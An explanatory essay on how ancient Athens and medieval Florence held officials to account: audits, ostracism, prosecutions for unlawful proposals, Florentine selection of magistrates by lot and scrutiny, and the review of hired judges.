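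Athenians were also forbidden to propose a crown, the usual public honour, for an official who had not yet passed his audit. Aeschines prosecuted Ctesiphon for proposing one for Demosthenes too early. Aeschines complained that proposers had been getting round the rule by adding that the man would be crowned once he had passed. He argued that this still harmed the city, because a jury would be reluctant to convict a man whom the people had already thanked.

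### Accounts during the year

An annual audit gave a dishonest treasurer months to hide a theft, so the Athenians also checked accounts during the year. The Council drew ten more auditors from its own members, and officials had to give them a statement of income and spending in every prytany. The city also sent inspectors to check on unusual risks. Costouros describes some who visited mercenary troops to catch commanders drawing pay for soldiers who did not exist.

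These checks did not have to be very reliable to deter theft. A treasurer who skimmed money in every prytany faced ten checks a year, so with the tenfold penalty, a 1.1 per cent chance of exposure and conviction at each would have been enough.

The demes also audited their own officials, and an inscription now in the Louvre shows one of them, Halai Aixonides on the coast south of Athens, tightening its rules. *Decreto di Euthemon con procedura di rendicontazione da Halai Aixonides* (Negro 2022) dates the inscription to 368/7 BC. On Euthemon's proposal, the deme ordered its demarch (chief official) and treasurers to put an account of receipts and spending in a box every month. At the end of the year, an examiner and his assistants, sworn in by the demarch, would audit the officials from the accounts in the box "and from no others". That year's officials had already been depositing monthly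 accounts voluntarily.

The box made it harder to invent a consistent story afterwards. An official who had understated his receipts in the spring could not replace that month's account when questioned in the summer. He had to decide on each lie when he wrote the account, without knowing what he would need to write in later ones. This worked only if nobody could open the box in the meantime, and the surviving text does not record who kept it.

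Historians have connected the decree with a theft in the deme, and Negro finds this reasonable, though there is no mention of one on the stone. The stone's right side and bottom are missing. Editors have supplied the month by which the audit had to finish. The penalties for disobedience are lost, but the words "and from no others" survive.

Another deme, probably Hagnous, put a check on its examiner as well as its officials. The examiner had to take his case to ten elected men, who voted in secret. A demarch they condemned could appeal to an assembly of the whole deme if at least thirty members attended. Faraguna uses this decree to argue that the demes ran their own audits without the city's examiners.

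### Aeschines and the embassy to Philip

The one audit that historians can follow in detail was about diplomacy rather than money. In 346 BC Athens made peace with Philip II of Macedon, and Aeschines and Demosthenes were both on the embassy sent to Macedon to settle it. The envoys came home in the last month of the Athenian year, and on the sixteenth Aeschines assured the Assembly that Philip would end a war in central Greece on terms that suited Athens and spared its allies, the Phocians. Demosthenes openly disagreed and declined to join the next embassy. Within weeks Philip had forced the Phocians to surrender.

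In Efstathiou's reconstruction, Demosthenes then asked the auditors to take his accounts at once. This would let him attack the other envoys as a man who had passed his own audit, and they would probably have to undergo theirs too. Aeschines arrived with a crowd of witnesses and objected that Demosthenes had already been audited and was no longer liable. The auditors sided with Demosthenes. All the envoys then declared that they had handled no public money except their travel expenses, which ended the financial part of the audit.

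Before the next embassy left, Demosthenes and an ally, Timarchus, lodged a written complaint with the examiner for Aeschines' tribe. The complaint did not stop Aeschines from going. Efstathiou supposes that the law made an exception for urgent missions, allowing an envoy to leave Attica once he had given his accounts to the auditors.

Aeschines replied by attacking the weaker of his two accusers. Athenian law barred men who had prostituted themselves from speaking in public, and he prosecuted Timarchus on that ground. The jury convicted Timarchus in late 346 or early 345, and he lost his civic rights, including the right to bring prosecutions. The trial had nothing to do with what Aeschines had done in Macedon, but it removed one accuser and frightened off others. Demosthenes, now alone, did not press the complaint until more than two years later.

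By 343 the peace was unpopular. Another politician, Hyperides, had impeached Philocrates, after whom the peace was named, and a court had sentenced Philocrates to death in his absence. The Athenians had also executed a man called Antiphon as Philip's agent, and the Areopagus had cancelled Aeschines' appointment to represent the city in a dispute over the temple on Delos. Demosthenes now brought his case to trial.

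Demosthenes told the jurors that an envoy was responsible for the reports he made, the advice he gave, his obedience to instructions, his use of time and, above all, whether he had acted corruptly or honestly. The hearing lasted one day. The jurors acquitted Aeschines, by thirty votes according to a later tradition.

Demosthenes had no account book to put before the jury, so he had to argue from the results of the peace that somebody must have paid Aeschines to recommend it. That argument was stronger in 343 than in 346, and he could wait because the accuser chose when to revive the complaint. The long delay therefore does not prove that the charge was malicious, and the acquittal does not prove that Aeschines was innocent. Efstathiou admits he cannot explain why the Athenians appointed Aeschines to another post in the meantime, since a man still awaiting the end of his audit should not have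 been able to take one.

### Blackmail and the choice of accusers

Oranges observes that the audit gave politicians an excellent and legal opportunity to attack their rivals, since they needed only a citizen with a reasonably convincing accusation. Some accusers wanted money. A defendant in 419/8 BC claimed that one of his opponents, Philocrates (a different man from the peacemaker), had blackmailed officials when they presented their accounts. In a speech from about 410, another speaker complains that lifelong scoundrels became honest men in the auditors' office by winning over their accusers. Both speakers were defending someone in court and had reason to exaggerate, but they expected the jurors to find the practice familiar.

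Blackmail harmed the audit in two ways. An honest official might pay to avoid the risk of a hostile jury, which made honesty more expensive, while a dishonest one could settle for less than the legal penalty. Suppose he has stolen 1,000 drachmas and faces a 30 per cent chance of a tenfold fine. The expected fine is 3,000, so he will give an accuser 900 to keep quiet, and he keeps 100 of what he stole. The open invitation to accusers limited such deals, because paying off one man did not stop any other citizen from coming forward.

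### How often the audit led to punishment

Nobody knows the conviction rate. Oranges went through the evidence from 478 to 330 BC, and Rhodes counts 23 certain and nine possible cases in her tables. If Athens had 700 magistrates a year throughout this period, about 100,000 audits took place, and we know of a case from fewer than one in 3,000 of them. This figure is almost no guide to how strict the audits were, because hardly anyone wrote about those of road commissioners and market inspectors. Costouros mentions that Theocrines was fined 700 drachmas at his audit, more than a thousand days' pay for a juror. Historians know of the fine only because it came up in a later lawsuit.

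Efstathiou also gives a legal reason for the low number of audit cases. In his view, which Rhodes and Oranges share, the audit was a preliminary inquiry, and any trial that followed took the form of another action, such as an impeachment, and was recorded under that name. This would explain why Hansen could collect many prosecutions of generals and politicians but very few audit cases. The surviving cases therefore show what kinds of trouble an audit could cause, but not how likely an ordinary official was to meet it.

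### Generals

Sixteen of Oranges's 23 certain cases concern generals, who held about one post in seventy. Historians such as Thucydides wrote about wars, so generals would dominate the record even if every official had faced the same risk. But the recorded trials were severe, and some punished failure as if it were corruption.

In 424 BC three generals came back from Sicily after the cities there had made peace among themselves. Thucydides reports that the Athenians banished two of them, Pythodorus and Sophocles (not the playwright), and fined the third, Eurymedon, because they believed the generals had been bribed to leave an island they could have conquered. He thought that recent successes had made the Athenians believe they could do anything. Rhodes notes that the Athenians examined the members of a board individually, sometimes with different results, as happened here. Thucydides was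 hardly neutral, since he went into exile himself soon afterwards for failing to save the city of Amphipolis, a case Oranges includes among the audits.

Paches, who captured the rebel city of Mytilene in 427, is said to have killed himself in the courtroom during his audit. In *Paches' Trial between Contemporary Echoes and Late Literary Tradition*, Oranges (2016) points out that the main historians of the campaign do not mention the trial. The story depends on Plutarch, who wrote five centuries later, and on an even later poem.

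The Athenians could also remove a general during his term, before any audit, by impeaching him (eisangelia) for treason or another grave offence. In 406 they deposed the generals who had just won the sea battle of Arginusae, because they had not rescued the shipwrecked crews. *Eisangelia and Euthyna* (Carawan 1987) shows that the prosecutors treated this failure as treason. The Assembly condemned eight generals together and executed the six who had come home. After about 361 the courts tried all impeachments, and the prescribed penalty was death. Until the later fourth century, an accuser did not risk a fine for winning less than a fifth of the votes.

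Such trials probably made commanders more cautious, and Thucydides gives two examples. The general Demosthenes, no relation of the orator, lost many men in Aetolia in 426 and stayed away from Athens, afraid of what the Athenians would do, until he had won a victory. In 413 Nicias refused to withdraw the army besieging Syracuse when retreat was still possible. He predicted that the soldiers then begging to leave would say in Athens that their generals had taken bribes to retreat, and he preferred to be killed by the enemy than unjustly convicted at home. The Syracusans destroyed the army and executed him.

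The deterrence rule explains what went wrong here. A jury that judges generals by the results of their campaigns is almost as likely to convict an honest general who loses as a dishonest one, so $p - q$ is close to zero. A more severe penalty then hardly helps, and it may do harm by leading honest generals to choose whatever is easiest to defend in court. No comparable evidence exists for civil officials. Most had routine duties and shared responsibility with nine colleagues, so they had fewer occasions to be punished for bad luck.

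Most magistrates faced the audit after a single year, but Oranges suggests that a re-elected general faced it only when he left the post. Rhodes agrees, at least for generals who stayed abroad from one year to the next. If so, the most powerful officials could postpone the audit for as long as they kept being re-elected. Until then, the Athenians relied on regular votes on magistrates' conduct and on the threat of impeachment.

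### Those who answered to nobody

Jurors and citizens who voted in the Assembly did not undergo the audit, although Aeschines told a jury that nobody escaped it. In Aristophanes' *Wasps* an old juror boasts that he and his friends, unlike any magistrate, do as they please without having to account for it. Oranges notes that comic poets often mocked jurors for this freedom.

The jurors' exemption from audit was awkward for democrats. In Herodotus, the speaker who defends the rule of the people objects that a king can do what he likes and account to nobody. Critics of Athens could make the same objection to its juries. In a speech for a murder trial, Antiphon says that the Athenians condemned ten treasurers of the allies' tribute for embezzlement, in the 450s or 440s. They had executed nine before they learned how the money had really gone missing, and only the tenth, Sosias, survived. If the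 story is true, none of the men who voted for the executions had to answer for them. Faraguna thinks that the charge may well have arisen at the treasurers' audit. Some scholars doubt the story because Antiphon is the only source, he gives few details, and his client had every reason to remind the jurors that courts make mistakes.

There were practical reasons to exempt jurors from audit. They voted in secret, so an auditor could not have found out who had supported a bad verdict. Each had one vote among several hundred and, because jurors were chosen by lot, little chance to sell it. Only another jury could have judged them, and its members would have been just as unaccountable. Final authority therefore rested with a large group of ordinary citizens who held power for a day. A man wrongly condemned by an angry jury had no recourse against the jurors, but the Athenians could punish the speaker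 who had misled the jury.

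## Athens: ostracism and prosecution for unlawful proposals

A man could lead the Assembly for years by speaking well, without holding a post, and the audit did not apply to him. Athens had two other procedures it could use against such a man. Ostracism exiled him for ten years without a charge or a trial. The graphe paranomon put him on trial before a jury for proposing an unlawful decree.

### The vote on potsherds

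Each year, around January, the Assembly decided by a simple majority whether to hold an ostracism. Nobody stood as a candidate. If the Assembly agreed, the ostracism vote followed around March, and the University of Giessen's *The Ostraca of the Kerameikos Excavation in Athens* describes the weeks in between as a time for political propaganda.

On the day of the vote, officials fenced off part of the agora and left ten entrances, one for each tribe. Each citizen handed in, face down, a piece of broken pottery (an ostrakon) on which he had scratched the name of the man he wanted to remove. Lang (2004), in *The Athenian Citizen*, adds that officials kept the voters inside the fence until everyone had voted, which would have stopped anyone from voting twice. The archons and the Council presided over the count.

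The man with the most votes had ten days to settle his affairs before leaving Attica for ten years. He kept his property and its income, his family could stay, and he returned with full citizen rights. In 481/0 BC, with a Persian invasion approaching, the Athenians recalled everyone they had ostracised. They also ruled that future exiles would permanently lose their citizenship if they lived nearer to Athens than the capes Geraestus and Scyllaeum.

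Ancient writers disagree about how many votes ostracism required. The historian Philochorus, in a passage from California State University, Northridge's collection of translated sources, says the leading man had to receive at least 6,000. Plutarch, in *Life of Aristides*, says the archons first counted all the sherds and declared the vote void if there were fewer than 6,000. Plutarch's rule would let 601 voters exile a man if 6,000 votes were spread almost evenly over ten names. Under Philochorus's rule, one citizen in five would have had to write the same name, even on Hansen's figure of 30,000 citizens.

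Most historians follow Plutarch on the 6,000 threshold for ostracism. BMCR's *Athenian ostracism and its original purpose* (2023), a review of a book by the historian Marek Węcowski, explains why the question is still open. Węcowski points out that the agora held many more people than the hill where the Assembly met, so a turnout well above 6,000 is plausible. This made the reviewer less confident in Plutarch. Węcowski himself argues that there was no threshold. He thinks the philosopher Theophrastus borrowed the number from the Assembly's rules and later writers copied him. The reviewer objects that this rejects both ancient versions in favour of a speculative chain of copying errors.

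Plutarch's version seems more likely, because the Athenians also required 6,000 votes in total for other decisions about individuals, such as grants of citizenship. Oddly, this rule meant that friends of the man most likely to be ostracized could save him by not voting. If 6,400 men were going to vote and 500 of his friends stayed at home, only 5,900 votes would be cast, too few for an ostracism.

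### The men they sent away

Węcowski counts twelve ostracisms as practically certain and two more as probable. Salamanca (2023), in *Pruning of the People*, accepts only nine as historically confirmed, some of them with approximate dates.

| Year BC | Man | Who he was |
|---|---|---|
| 487 | Hipparchus | A relative of the expelled tyrants |
| 486 | Megacles | A leading member of the rich Alcmeonid family |
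| 485 | Name lost | Another "friend of the tyrants" |
| 484 | Xanthippus | Father of Pericles, and the first victim with no link to the tyrants |
| 482 | Aristides | Opponent of Themistocles in a dispute over building a fleet |
| 471 | Megacles again | Notorious for his ostentatious way of life |
| about 470 | Themistocles | The leader behind the naval victory over Persia at Salamis |
| 461 | Cimon | A general friendly to Sparta |
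| about 460 | Alcibiades the Elder | Grandfather of the famous general |
| about 442 | Thucydides, son of Melesias | Chief rival of Pericles (not the historian) |
| about 416 | Hyperbolus | A popular speaker |

Five of these men were ostracized within a six-year period, and the other six over about 55 years. The Assembly recalled Cimon before his ten years were up, on a motion by Pericles, when it needed someone who could make peace with Sparta quickly.

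### What the sherds show

After the count, the Athenians treated the sherds as rubbish and used them to fill potholes, for example, so archaeologists have found them in large numbers. Giessen puts the total at more than 10,500. About 9,000 of these come from the German excavation in the Kerameikos, the potters' quarter, where most lay in an old channel of the river Eridanos. IndiePubs, which sells Lang's 1990 catalogue of the finds from the agora, gives 1,145 for that site. Sickinger (2017) published a further deposit of more than 150 in *New Ostraka from the Athenian Agora*. Those sherds bear the names of five men and probably date from the vote that ostracized Xanthippus.

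The great Kerameikos deposit contains 4,176 sherds against Megacles. Historians disagree about whether he was ostracised once or twice, and about which vote the sherds come from. Mattingly (1991), in *The Practice of Ostracism at Athens*, assigned them to 486 and objected that the case for a second exile depended on one sentence in a speech by Lysias. Giessen and Węcowski prefer 471. Sherds naming Megacles, Themistocles, Cimon and Aristides fit together, so voters must have written different names on pieces of the same pots. If most of the sherds come from a single vote, the 4,176 against Megacles and the 1,696 against Themistocles that Mattingly cites add up to 5,872, and the other names must take the turnout well past 6,000. This does not settle the dispute over the 6,000 threshold, since nobody knows how many sherds are missing.

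Most of the sherds look like the work of individual voters. They contain spelling mistakes, corrections, drawings and abuse. Many carry accusations that a man called Callias, otherwise unknown, sided with Persia. A few bear the name *Limos*, "Hunger", as though the voters wanted to banish it.

In a well on the north slope of the Acropolis, the excavator Oscar Broneer found 191 sherds, almost all of them against Themistocles. Most are the bases of drinking cups, according to Dickinson College Commentaries. World History Encyclopedia notes that recognisably few people wrote them and raises the possibility that Themistocles' rivals were handing out ballots to fix the vote.

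Somebody had certainly prepared sherds in bulk for an ostracism. They lay in a well and not among the counted votes, so they were probably left over. Preparing them in bulk does not prove fraud, because a voter could refuse a ready-made sherd or scratch out the name. Many citizens wrote badly or not at all and needed help. In Plutarch's well-known story, a man who cannot write asks Aristides, without recognizing him, to put "Aristides" on his sherd, because he is tired of hearing Aristides called "the Just". Aristides writes the name.

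The sherds from the well suggest that a group with time and a supply of cups could make it easier to vote against its enemy than against anyone else. Because the vote had no candidates, a few hundred coordinated ballots could outweigh a larger number scattered over many names. But 191 ballots are about 3 per cent of 6,000, and the finds do not show how many more the group had already given out.

### What ostracism was for

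The *Athenian Constitution* says that Cleisthenes introduced ostracism out of suspicion of powerful men, because the tyrant Peisistratus had started as a popular leader and general. Three of the first victims were friends of the tyrants, which fits this explanation. But Giessen points out that ostracism was a poor defence against a coup, because the vote took two months to arrange, removed one man a year and left him his fortune. The law also went unused for about twenty years. In a fragment, the historian Androtion seems to say that the Athenians passed the law only just before they ostracised Hipparchus, but Węcowski and most scholars think the text is corrupt.

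G. E. M. de Ste Croix saw ostracism as a way to settle disputes over policy. As Classics for All summarises his view, the proper target was a politician who led the opposition to the majority on some crucial matter. This view fits Aristides, whose departure cleared the way for the fleet, and Thucydides, whose departure left Pericles without a serious rival. It fits Megacles less well, because the complaints on his sherds are about his luxury.

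Sara Forsdyke argues in *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy* (2005), which Salamanca discusses, that ostracism gave the people a power that noble families had used against one another. Before the democracy, a faction that won a struggle drove out its opponents, who then gathered allies abroad and fought their way back. Cleisthenes himself had to leave Athens in 508 BC when his rival Isagoras called in the king of Sparta. Under the new law the people decided who left and for how long, and the mild terms gave the exile a reason to wait. Salamanca thinks this account still puts too much weight on the expulsion. In her view, the public debate, the vote and the exile's eventual return also taught the community and the exile what democracy expected of its leaders.

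Węcowski starts from how seldom the Athenians used the procedure. He argues that Cleisthenes meant to place politicians in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory in which each player is tempted to betray the other but both do worse if both give in. A leader might want a vote in order to lose a rival, but once the Assembly had agreed to hold one he could not control which names people wrote. Let $r$ be the chance that the rival goes, $s$ the chance that the leader himself goes, $V$ the value of being rid of the rival and $L$ the cost of ten years away. Pushing for a vote pays only if

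$$rV > sL.$$

A leader who values staying in Athens more than his rival's absence will not seek an ostracism if each of them faces a 40 per cent risk of exile. The long gaps between ostracisms would then mean that the threat was working.

This explains the leaders' caution well, though the inequality describes a gamble more than a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always does better by betraying. The BMCR reviewer raises the more serious objection that explaining how ostracism worked does not establish why Cleisthenes introduced it, and he may simply have had a particular enemy in mind.

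Forsdyke's explanation covers the most cases, because the people could have many reasons for wanting to bring a prominent man down. It also explains the mild penalty. The voters heard no evidence and punished no specific act, so they were bound to exile some men who had done nothing wrong. Confiscating their property as well would have made each mistake far more harmful.

### The end of ostracism

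Plutarch says the Athenians gave up ostracism because of the last one, in which they exiled Hyperbolus. In his account, the people were about to choose between two powerful rivals, Alcibiades and Nicias, who secretly agreed to turn their followers against Hyperbolus instead. The Athenians felt that the two men had made a mockery of the vote.

Suppose that 7,000 men vote and each of the two leaders has 2,500 followers. If each group votes against the other's leader, both leaders receive at least 2,500 votes, and the 2,000 uncommitted men decide which of them is ostracized. If both groups vote against Hyperbolus instead, he receives at least 5,000 votes and neither leader can receive more than 2,000.

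Whether the pact happened is less certain. The historian Thucydides, who lived through these years, says only that the Athenians ostracised Hyperbolus because he was a scoundrel and a disgrace to the city. Plutarch also knew a version in which Alcibiades made the pact with another politician, Phaeax. The BMCR reviewer warns against accepting the ancient caricature of Hyperbolus as a nobody, since Aristophanes implies that he was a leading politician.

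The law survived, and the Assembly was still voting each year on whether to hold an ostracism when the *Athenian Constitution* was written, almost a century later. Węcowski takes this as evidence that the threat went on restraining politicians. It seems unlikely to have restrained them much, since nobody had carried it out for decades. By then Athenians had a better way to stop a politician, the graphe paranomon (prosecution for an unlawful proposal), which targeted a named man over a specific act. The earliest known case that looks like one dates from 415 BC, about a year after Hyperbolus left.

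### Prosecuting the proposer

Any citizen with full rights could bring a graphe paranomon. He declared on oath, usually in the Assembly, that he would prosecute a proposal as unlawful, and the oath suspended the measure until a court had ruled. He could do this before or after the Assembly passed the decree. In *The Arginousai Trial and «Judicial Review»*, Carawan uses a case from the 350s to show how early a challenge could come. Euctemon had proposed, through the Council, that the city recover the money from a captured merchant ship. The Assembly clearly favoured the idea on a preliminary show of hands, and Androtion, one of the men who would have had to pay, then lodged his challenge. According to Demosthenes, the jury found the proposal lawful.

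The accuser could argue that a decree contradicted a law or that its proposer had introduced it improperly, for instance without first taking it to the Council. A jury of at least 501 heard the case. According to Aeschines, the court divided the day into three parts, measured by a water clock. The accuser spoke in the first part and the proposer and his supporters in the second, and the jury then voted on whether the decree was unlawful. If the jury condemned the decree, it was annulled, and the court used the third part to decide the penalty.

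The penalty was usually a fine, which could be small or ruinous. In about 348 BC a jury convicted Apollodorus of unlawfully proposing that the people vote on using surplus money for war. His accuser, Stephanus, asked for a fine of fifteen talents, or 90,000 drachmas, but the jury set it at one talent. A man convicted three times lost the right to make proposals. *The time limit (prothesmia) in the graphe paranomon* describes the death penalty as a hypothetical but very remote possibility.

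The proposer's liability ended after a year. The same article quotes an ancient summary of the rule, which covers both laws and decrees. Other sources confirm the limit for laws, but Carawan has suggested that the mention of decrees may be a mistake. The limit was short compared with the five years that the Society for Classical Studies gives as typical for most other cases. After a year, a court could still strike the measure down, but it could not punish the proposer. In 355/4 BC Demosthenes attacked a law of Leptines that abolished the tax exemptions of public benefactors, but the year had passed, so Leptines faced no penalty even if the court struck down the law. Without some such limit, proposers would have been open to prosecution for life whenever political opinion turned against them.

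Accusers also risked a penalty. One who won less than a fifth of the votes was fined 1,000 drachmas, or 2,000 days' pay for a juror, and lost the right to bring prosecutions of that kind. On a jury of 501, he needed 101 votes to avoid this. Because the Athenians drew jurors by lot from a large pool, the rule sharply separated hopeless cases from merely losing ones. An accuser supported by 15 per cent of the pool was almost certain to miss 101 votes. One supported by 30 per cent would still lose, but he could expect about 150 votes, and his chance of falling below 101 was less than one in a million. The rule therefore discouraged baseless suits without deterring accusers who had a reasonable argument and an uncertain chance of winning.

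### Ctesiphon's crown

In 336 BC Ctesiphon proposed that the city award Demosthenes a gold crown and announce it in the theatre at the Great Dionysia, the city's main dramatic festival. Demosthenes had recently been a commissioner for rebuilding the city walls and had contributed his own money. The Council approved the proposal, but Aeschines suspended it by lodging a graphe paranomon, a prosecution for an unlawful proposal. Seven years earlier, Demosthenes had prosecuted Aeschines over the embassy to Philip and failed to convict him. The case against Ctesiphon did not come to trial until 330. Nobody has fully explained the delay, but by then Philip was dead, his son Alexander had conquered much of the Persian empire, and a Spartan rising against Macedon had failed.

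Aeschines made three legal objections. Ctesiphon had proposed the crown before Demosthenes passed his audit, which the law forbade. The law also required the city to announce its crowns in the Assembly, not in the theatre. Finally, it was illegal to put false statements into public documents, and Aeschines said the decree did so by claiming that Demosthenes always spoke and acted in the best interests of the people.

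Demosthenes answered that the crown was for his gift, and nobody has to submit accounts for giving away his own money. He also cited a law which, he said, allowed an announcement in the theatre if the people voted for one. He most wanted to discuss the third charge, which let him defend his whole career, including the war against Philip that had ended in a crushing defeat at Chaeronea in 338. Aeschines asked the jury to make Demosthenes answer the charges in the order they had heard them, starting with the law. Demosthenes insisted on his right to arrange his own defence, dealt with the technical points briefly in the middle, and spent most of his time arguing that Athens had been right to fight even though it had lost.

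Aeschines received less than a fifth of the votes. He left Athens and is said to have ended up teaching rhetoric on Rhodes.

Aeschines' first objection was probably sound. The audit rule was clear, and Demosthenes' distinction between the office and the gift looks like an evasion, since his gift went to the work he was supervising. The jurors do not seem to have cared. Aeschines' third charge invited them to treat the verdict as a judgment on resisting Macedon, and few of them would have voted to call that a mistake. The case also shows the risk of suspending a decree until trial. An accusation that won over fewer than one juror in five had held this one up for six years. Aeschines had to pay 1,000 drachmas and lost the right to bring such cases.

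### Law or rivalry

Defenders of the procedure stress its effect on the Assembly. *Athenian Constitutionalism*, a study of how Athens made law, describes a hierarchy in which decrees had to conform to the laws, and the people had to follow rules enforced by the courts when they made laws. The oligarchs of 411 BC evidently thought the procedure mattered. Thucydides reports that they had the Assembly abolish the penalties for unlawful proposals before they asked it to replace the democracy.

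According to the economist Lyttkens, politicians aimed the graphe paranomon largely at honorary decrees, like the one for Demosthenes. He suggests that they learned from these trials how much support they and their rivals had, which may have helped to keep political life stable. Hansen's catalogue of the known cases relies heavily on surviving speeches, so it favours quarrels between famous orators. Still, honours made up a large part of what the Assembly decreed, and they gave rivals an easy opportunity to attack. Aeschines claims that an older politician, Aristophon, used to boast of having been acquitted seventy-five times. The figure may be exaggerated, but the boast suggests that proposers expected such suits as a normal part of politics.

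The procedure could still be useful when rivals brought the charges, because Athens had no public prosecutor and a politician's enemies had both the motive to read his decrees closely and the skill to argue against them. But jurors judged the legality of the decree and the proposer himself in a single vote, so his popularity or unpopularity could matter more than the strength of the legal objection.

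The procedure was least reliable when the Assembly was angry. In 406 BC Callixenus proposed that the people judge the Arginusae generals in a single vote, without separate trials. Xenophon says that Euryptolemus and several others announced a graphe paranomon, which should have suspended the proposal. The crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing as they wished, and another speaker moved that the objectors be judged in the same vote as the generals. The objectors withdrew the charge, and the Assembly condemned the generals. The Athenians later regretted the verdict and voted to prosecute Callixenus and others for deceiving them, but he escaped before trial.

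Politicians also found a way to avoid the risk, because the law punished the man whose name was on the proposal, whoever had devised it. Apollodorus later accused Stephanus of having made a living early in his career by putting his name to other people's motions for a fee. Stephanus had prosecuted him, so Apollodorus was not an impartial witness, but politicians would have had good reason to pay for such an arrangement. The hired man paid the fine if the jury condemned the decree, and the politician could then hire someone else.

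## Florence: names drawn from bags, two-month terms and bars on reappointment

Athens examined men after drawing their names, while Florence screened them before the draw. From 1328 a commission voted in secret on which citizens were fit for the highest offices. Officials put the approved names into bags, and every two months a notary drew a new government from them. This let the Florentines exclude unsuitable men in advance, but it also let the commission decide whose names could be drawn.

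The older method had caused regular trouble. At first the outgoing priors, together with advisers and the heads of the major guilds, chose the next board, so a faction that held the priorate could try to keep it. Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, a guide to the surviving records of the drawings, reports that in November 1301 Corso Donati, whose supporters included French troops, forced the election of a substitute board made up entirely of his own faction, and that Dante, a former prior, went into exile soon afterwards. It also reports that in 1304, and again between 1313 and 1316, the ruling group responded to civil strife by nearly doubling the number of priors.

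### From the vote to the palace

The new system filled three bodies, which the Florentines called the Tre Maggiori, or three greatest offices. The Signoria ran the government and proposed laws. Two advisory colleges, the Twelve Good Men and the standard-bearers of the militia companies, discussed its proposals, and some of these then went to larger citizen councils. After a reform in 1343, the numbers were as follows.

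| Body | Members | Term | Places to fill each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signoria (eight priors and the standard-bearer of justice) | 9 | Two months | 54 |
| Twelve Good Men | 12 | Three months | 48 |
| Standard-bearers of the militia companies | 16 | Four months | 48 |

That makes 150 places a year.

At least in the early years, a candidate had to practise his guild's trade, not just belong to the guild. Ideally, the city held a scrutiny every five years or so, in which a special commission voted on the proposed names. A group in power could gain by delaying the next scrutiny, while a political crisis usually brought one forward. Officials kept separate bags for the seven major guilds, which included bankers, wool masters and lawyers, and for the fourteen minor ones, such as butchers, smiths and bakers. From the end of the 1340s, six of the eight priors came from the major guilds and two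 from the minor, and each quarter of the city supplied two priors.

The bags stayed in a locked chest in the sacristy of Santa Croce. In the last days before a new Signoria took office, officials carried the chest to the palace and opened it in front of the sitting Signoria and the colleges. A notary drew names from the oldest bags first, because a new scrutiny did not cancel the rights of men who had passed an earlier one. For each name, the officials checked whether the man could serve at that moment. If he could, he was *seduto* ("seated"). If not, he was only *veduto* ("seen"), and the notary drew again until he had filled every seat.

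Most of the names the notary drew did not lead to a man taking office. Brown University's *About this version of the Tratte data* estimates that he drew about 1,200 names in 1430 to fill 150 places, or about eight for every man seated. It introduces a database of 82,174 records for the three offices, which the historian David Herlihy began and his colleagues finished after his death.

The priors of Florence served for two months, whereas most Athenian officials served for a year. A man who wanted a favour from the Signoria did not know until a few days before each term whom he would have to win over, and any friends he had on the board would soon leave it. But the priors had little time to learn their work. For advice they called in experienced citizens, at meetings that *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) describes as an informal "inner elite".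 *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407* (Witt, 1976) quotes the chronicler Giovanni Cavalcanti, who complained to friends in the 1420s that people were conducting the government outside the palace. His friends told him that "many were elected to office but few to the government". According to Witt, most modern historians accept this as a fair description of Florence from 1382 until the Medici took over.

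### Debtors, children and dead men

The Florentines called a bar on taking up office a *divieto*, or prohibition. The registers often give "general divieto" as the reason for a rejection without explaining it. The database's editors worked out that it usually meant the man already held another office, had held office too recently, or had an immediate family member in office.

The bars on double office and on a quick return kept one man from accumulating posts or keeping them for long. The bar on relatives addressed a problem that Athens had mostly handled through large numbers. Padgett and Ansell studied 92 elite clans and found a median of nine households in each, and a single household might include a father and several brothers active in politics. Without the bar, a clan with that many names in the bags could have put two or three men on a board of nine. By the early fifteenth century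 the rules on office-holding increasingly treated the clan as one legal unit. The bars were temporary, like the waiting periods in Venice and unlike the lifetime limits in Athens.

Age was another ground for rejection. The standard-bearer of justice had to be forty, and most other officials thirty. Fathers increasingly entered the names of sons who were far too young, and in 1429 the city began to require a declaration of each candidate's date of birth. Brown University's *Getting started with searching the data file* reports that Lorenzo de' Medici, later called the Magnificent, passed a scrutiny at four and that the notary first drew his name for the priorate when he was five. It also reports that the name of his grandfather Cosimo, who died in 1464, came out of a bag in 1465. After the plague of 1348, the city had to open the bags and read out the names to find out who was still alive.

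Unpaid tax also kept men out of office. The city listed its debtors in a register called the *specchio*, or mirror, and a man on the list could not take his seat. *Patronage, Citizenship, and the Stalled Emergence of the Modern State* (2005) reports that in 1427, in a group of 401 wealthy and politically important households, 18 per cent owed money on earlier forced loans. The rule gave the city power over men who wanted the honour of office. It also gave power to anybody rich enough to pay other people's taxes, because a man who owed his eligibility to such a loan would find it hard to vote against the lender. In April 1431 Niccolò Tinucci wrote to the banker Averardo de' Medici that he did not expect to be on the list, but asked him to pay whatever was owed if he was, and promised to send the money back by the first post.

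Some of the rejections look deliberate. Cosimo de' Medici, one of the richest men in Europe, was recorded as a tax debtor when his name was drawn for militia standard-bearer in 1436 and 1440. The editors suspected a mistake in their data, but when they checked the registers, he was listed there as in arrears. They suggest that he may have been avoiding the post, which wealthy families regarded as rather menial.

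### The judge from another city

Like many Italian cities, Florence hired an outsider, the *podestà*, as chief judge, because the Florentines did not trust one another to judge criminal cases. A man from elsewhere had no relatives in the city to protect and no old quarrels to settle. He brought his own staff. The danger was that he would take bribes during his contract and then leave when it ended.

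The cities reviewed a hired judge's conduct at the end of his term, in a process called the *sindacato*. The judge and his staff had to stay while reviewers examined their conduct and heard complaints, much as Athenian officials had to stay for their audit. The rule was even more necessary for a hired judge, because his house, land and family were in another state, where the city could not seize them.

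Bologna's statutes defined which kinds of official misconduct counted as corruption and prescribed the sindacato as a remedy. *Fighting Corruption in the Italian City-State* (2017), a study of fourteenth-century Perugia, notes that audits of officials existed throughout the Italian peninsula but were most prominent and best documented in the city-states.

Boccaccio expected his readers to know the procedure. In a comic story in the *Decameron*, three Florentine pranksters shout at a visiting judge from both sides in a sham lawsuit until he is too confused to rule. They then accuse him of refusing them justice, and one swears to take it up at the sindacato. The story also hints at a weakness. Reviewers who would never again need anything from a departing judge had little reason either to go easy on him or to protect him from a malicious complaint, so $p$ and $q$ in the deterrence rule could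 rise together.

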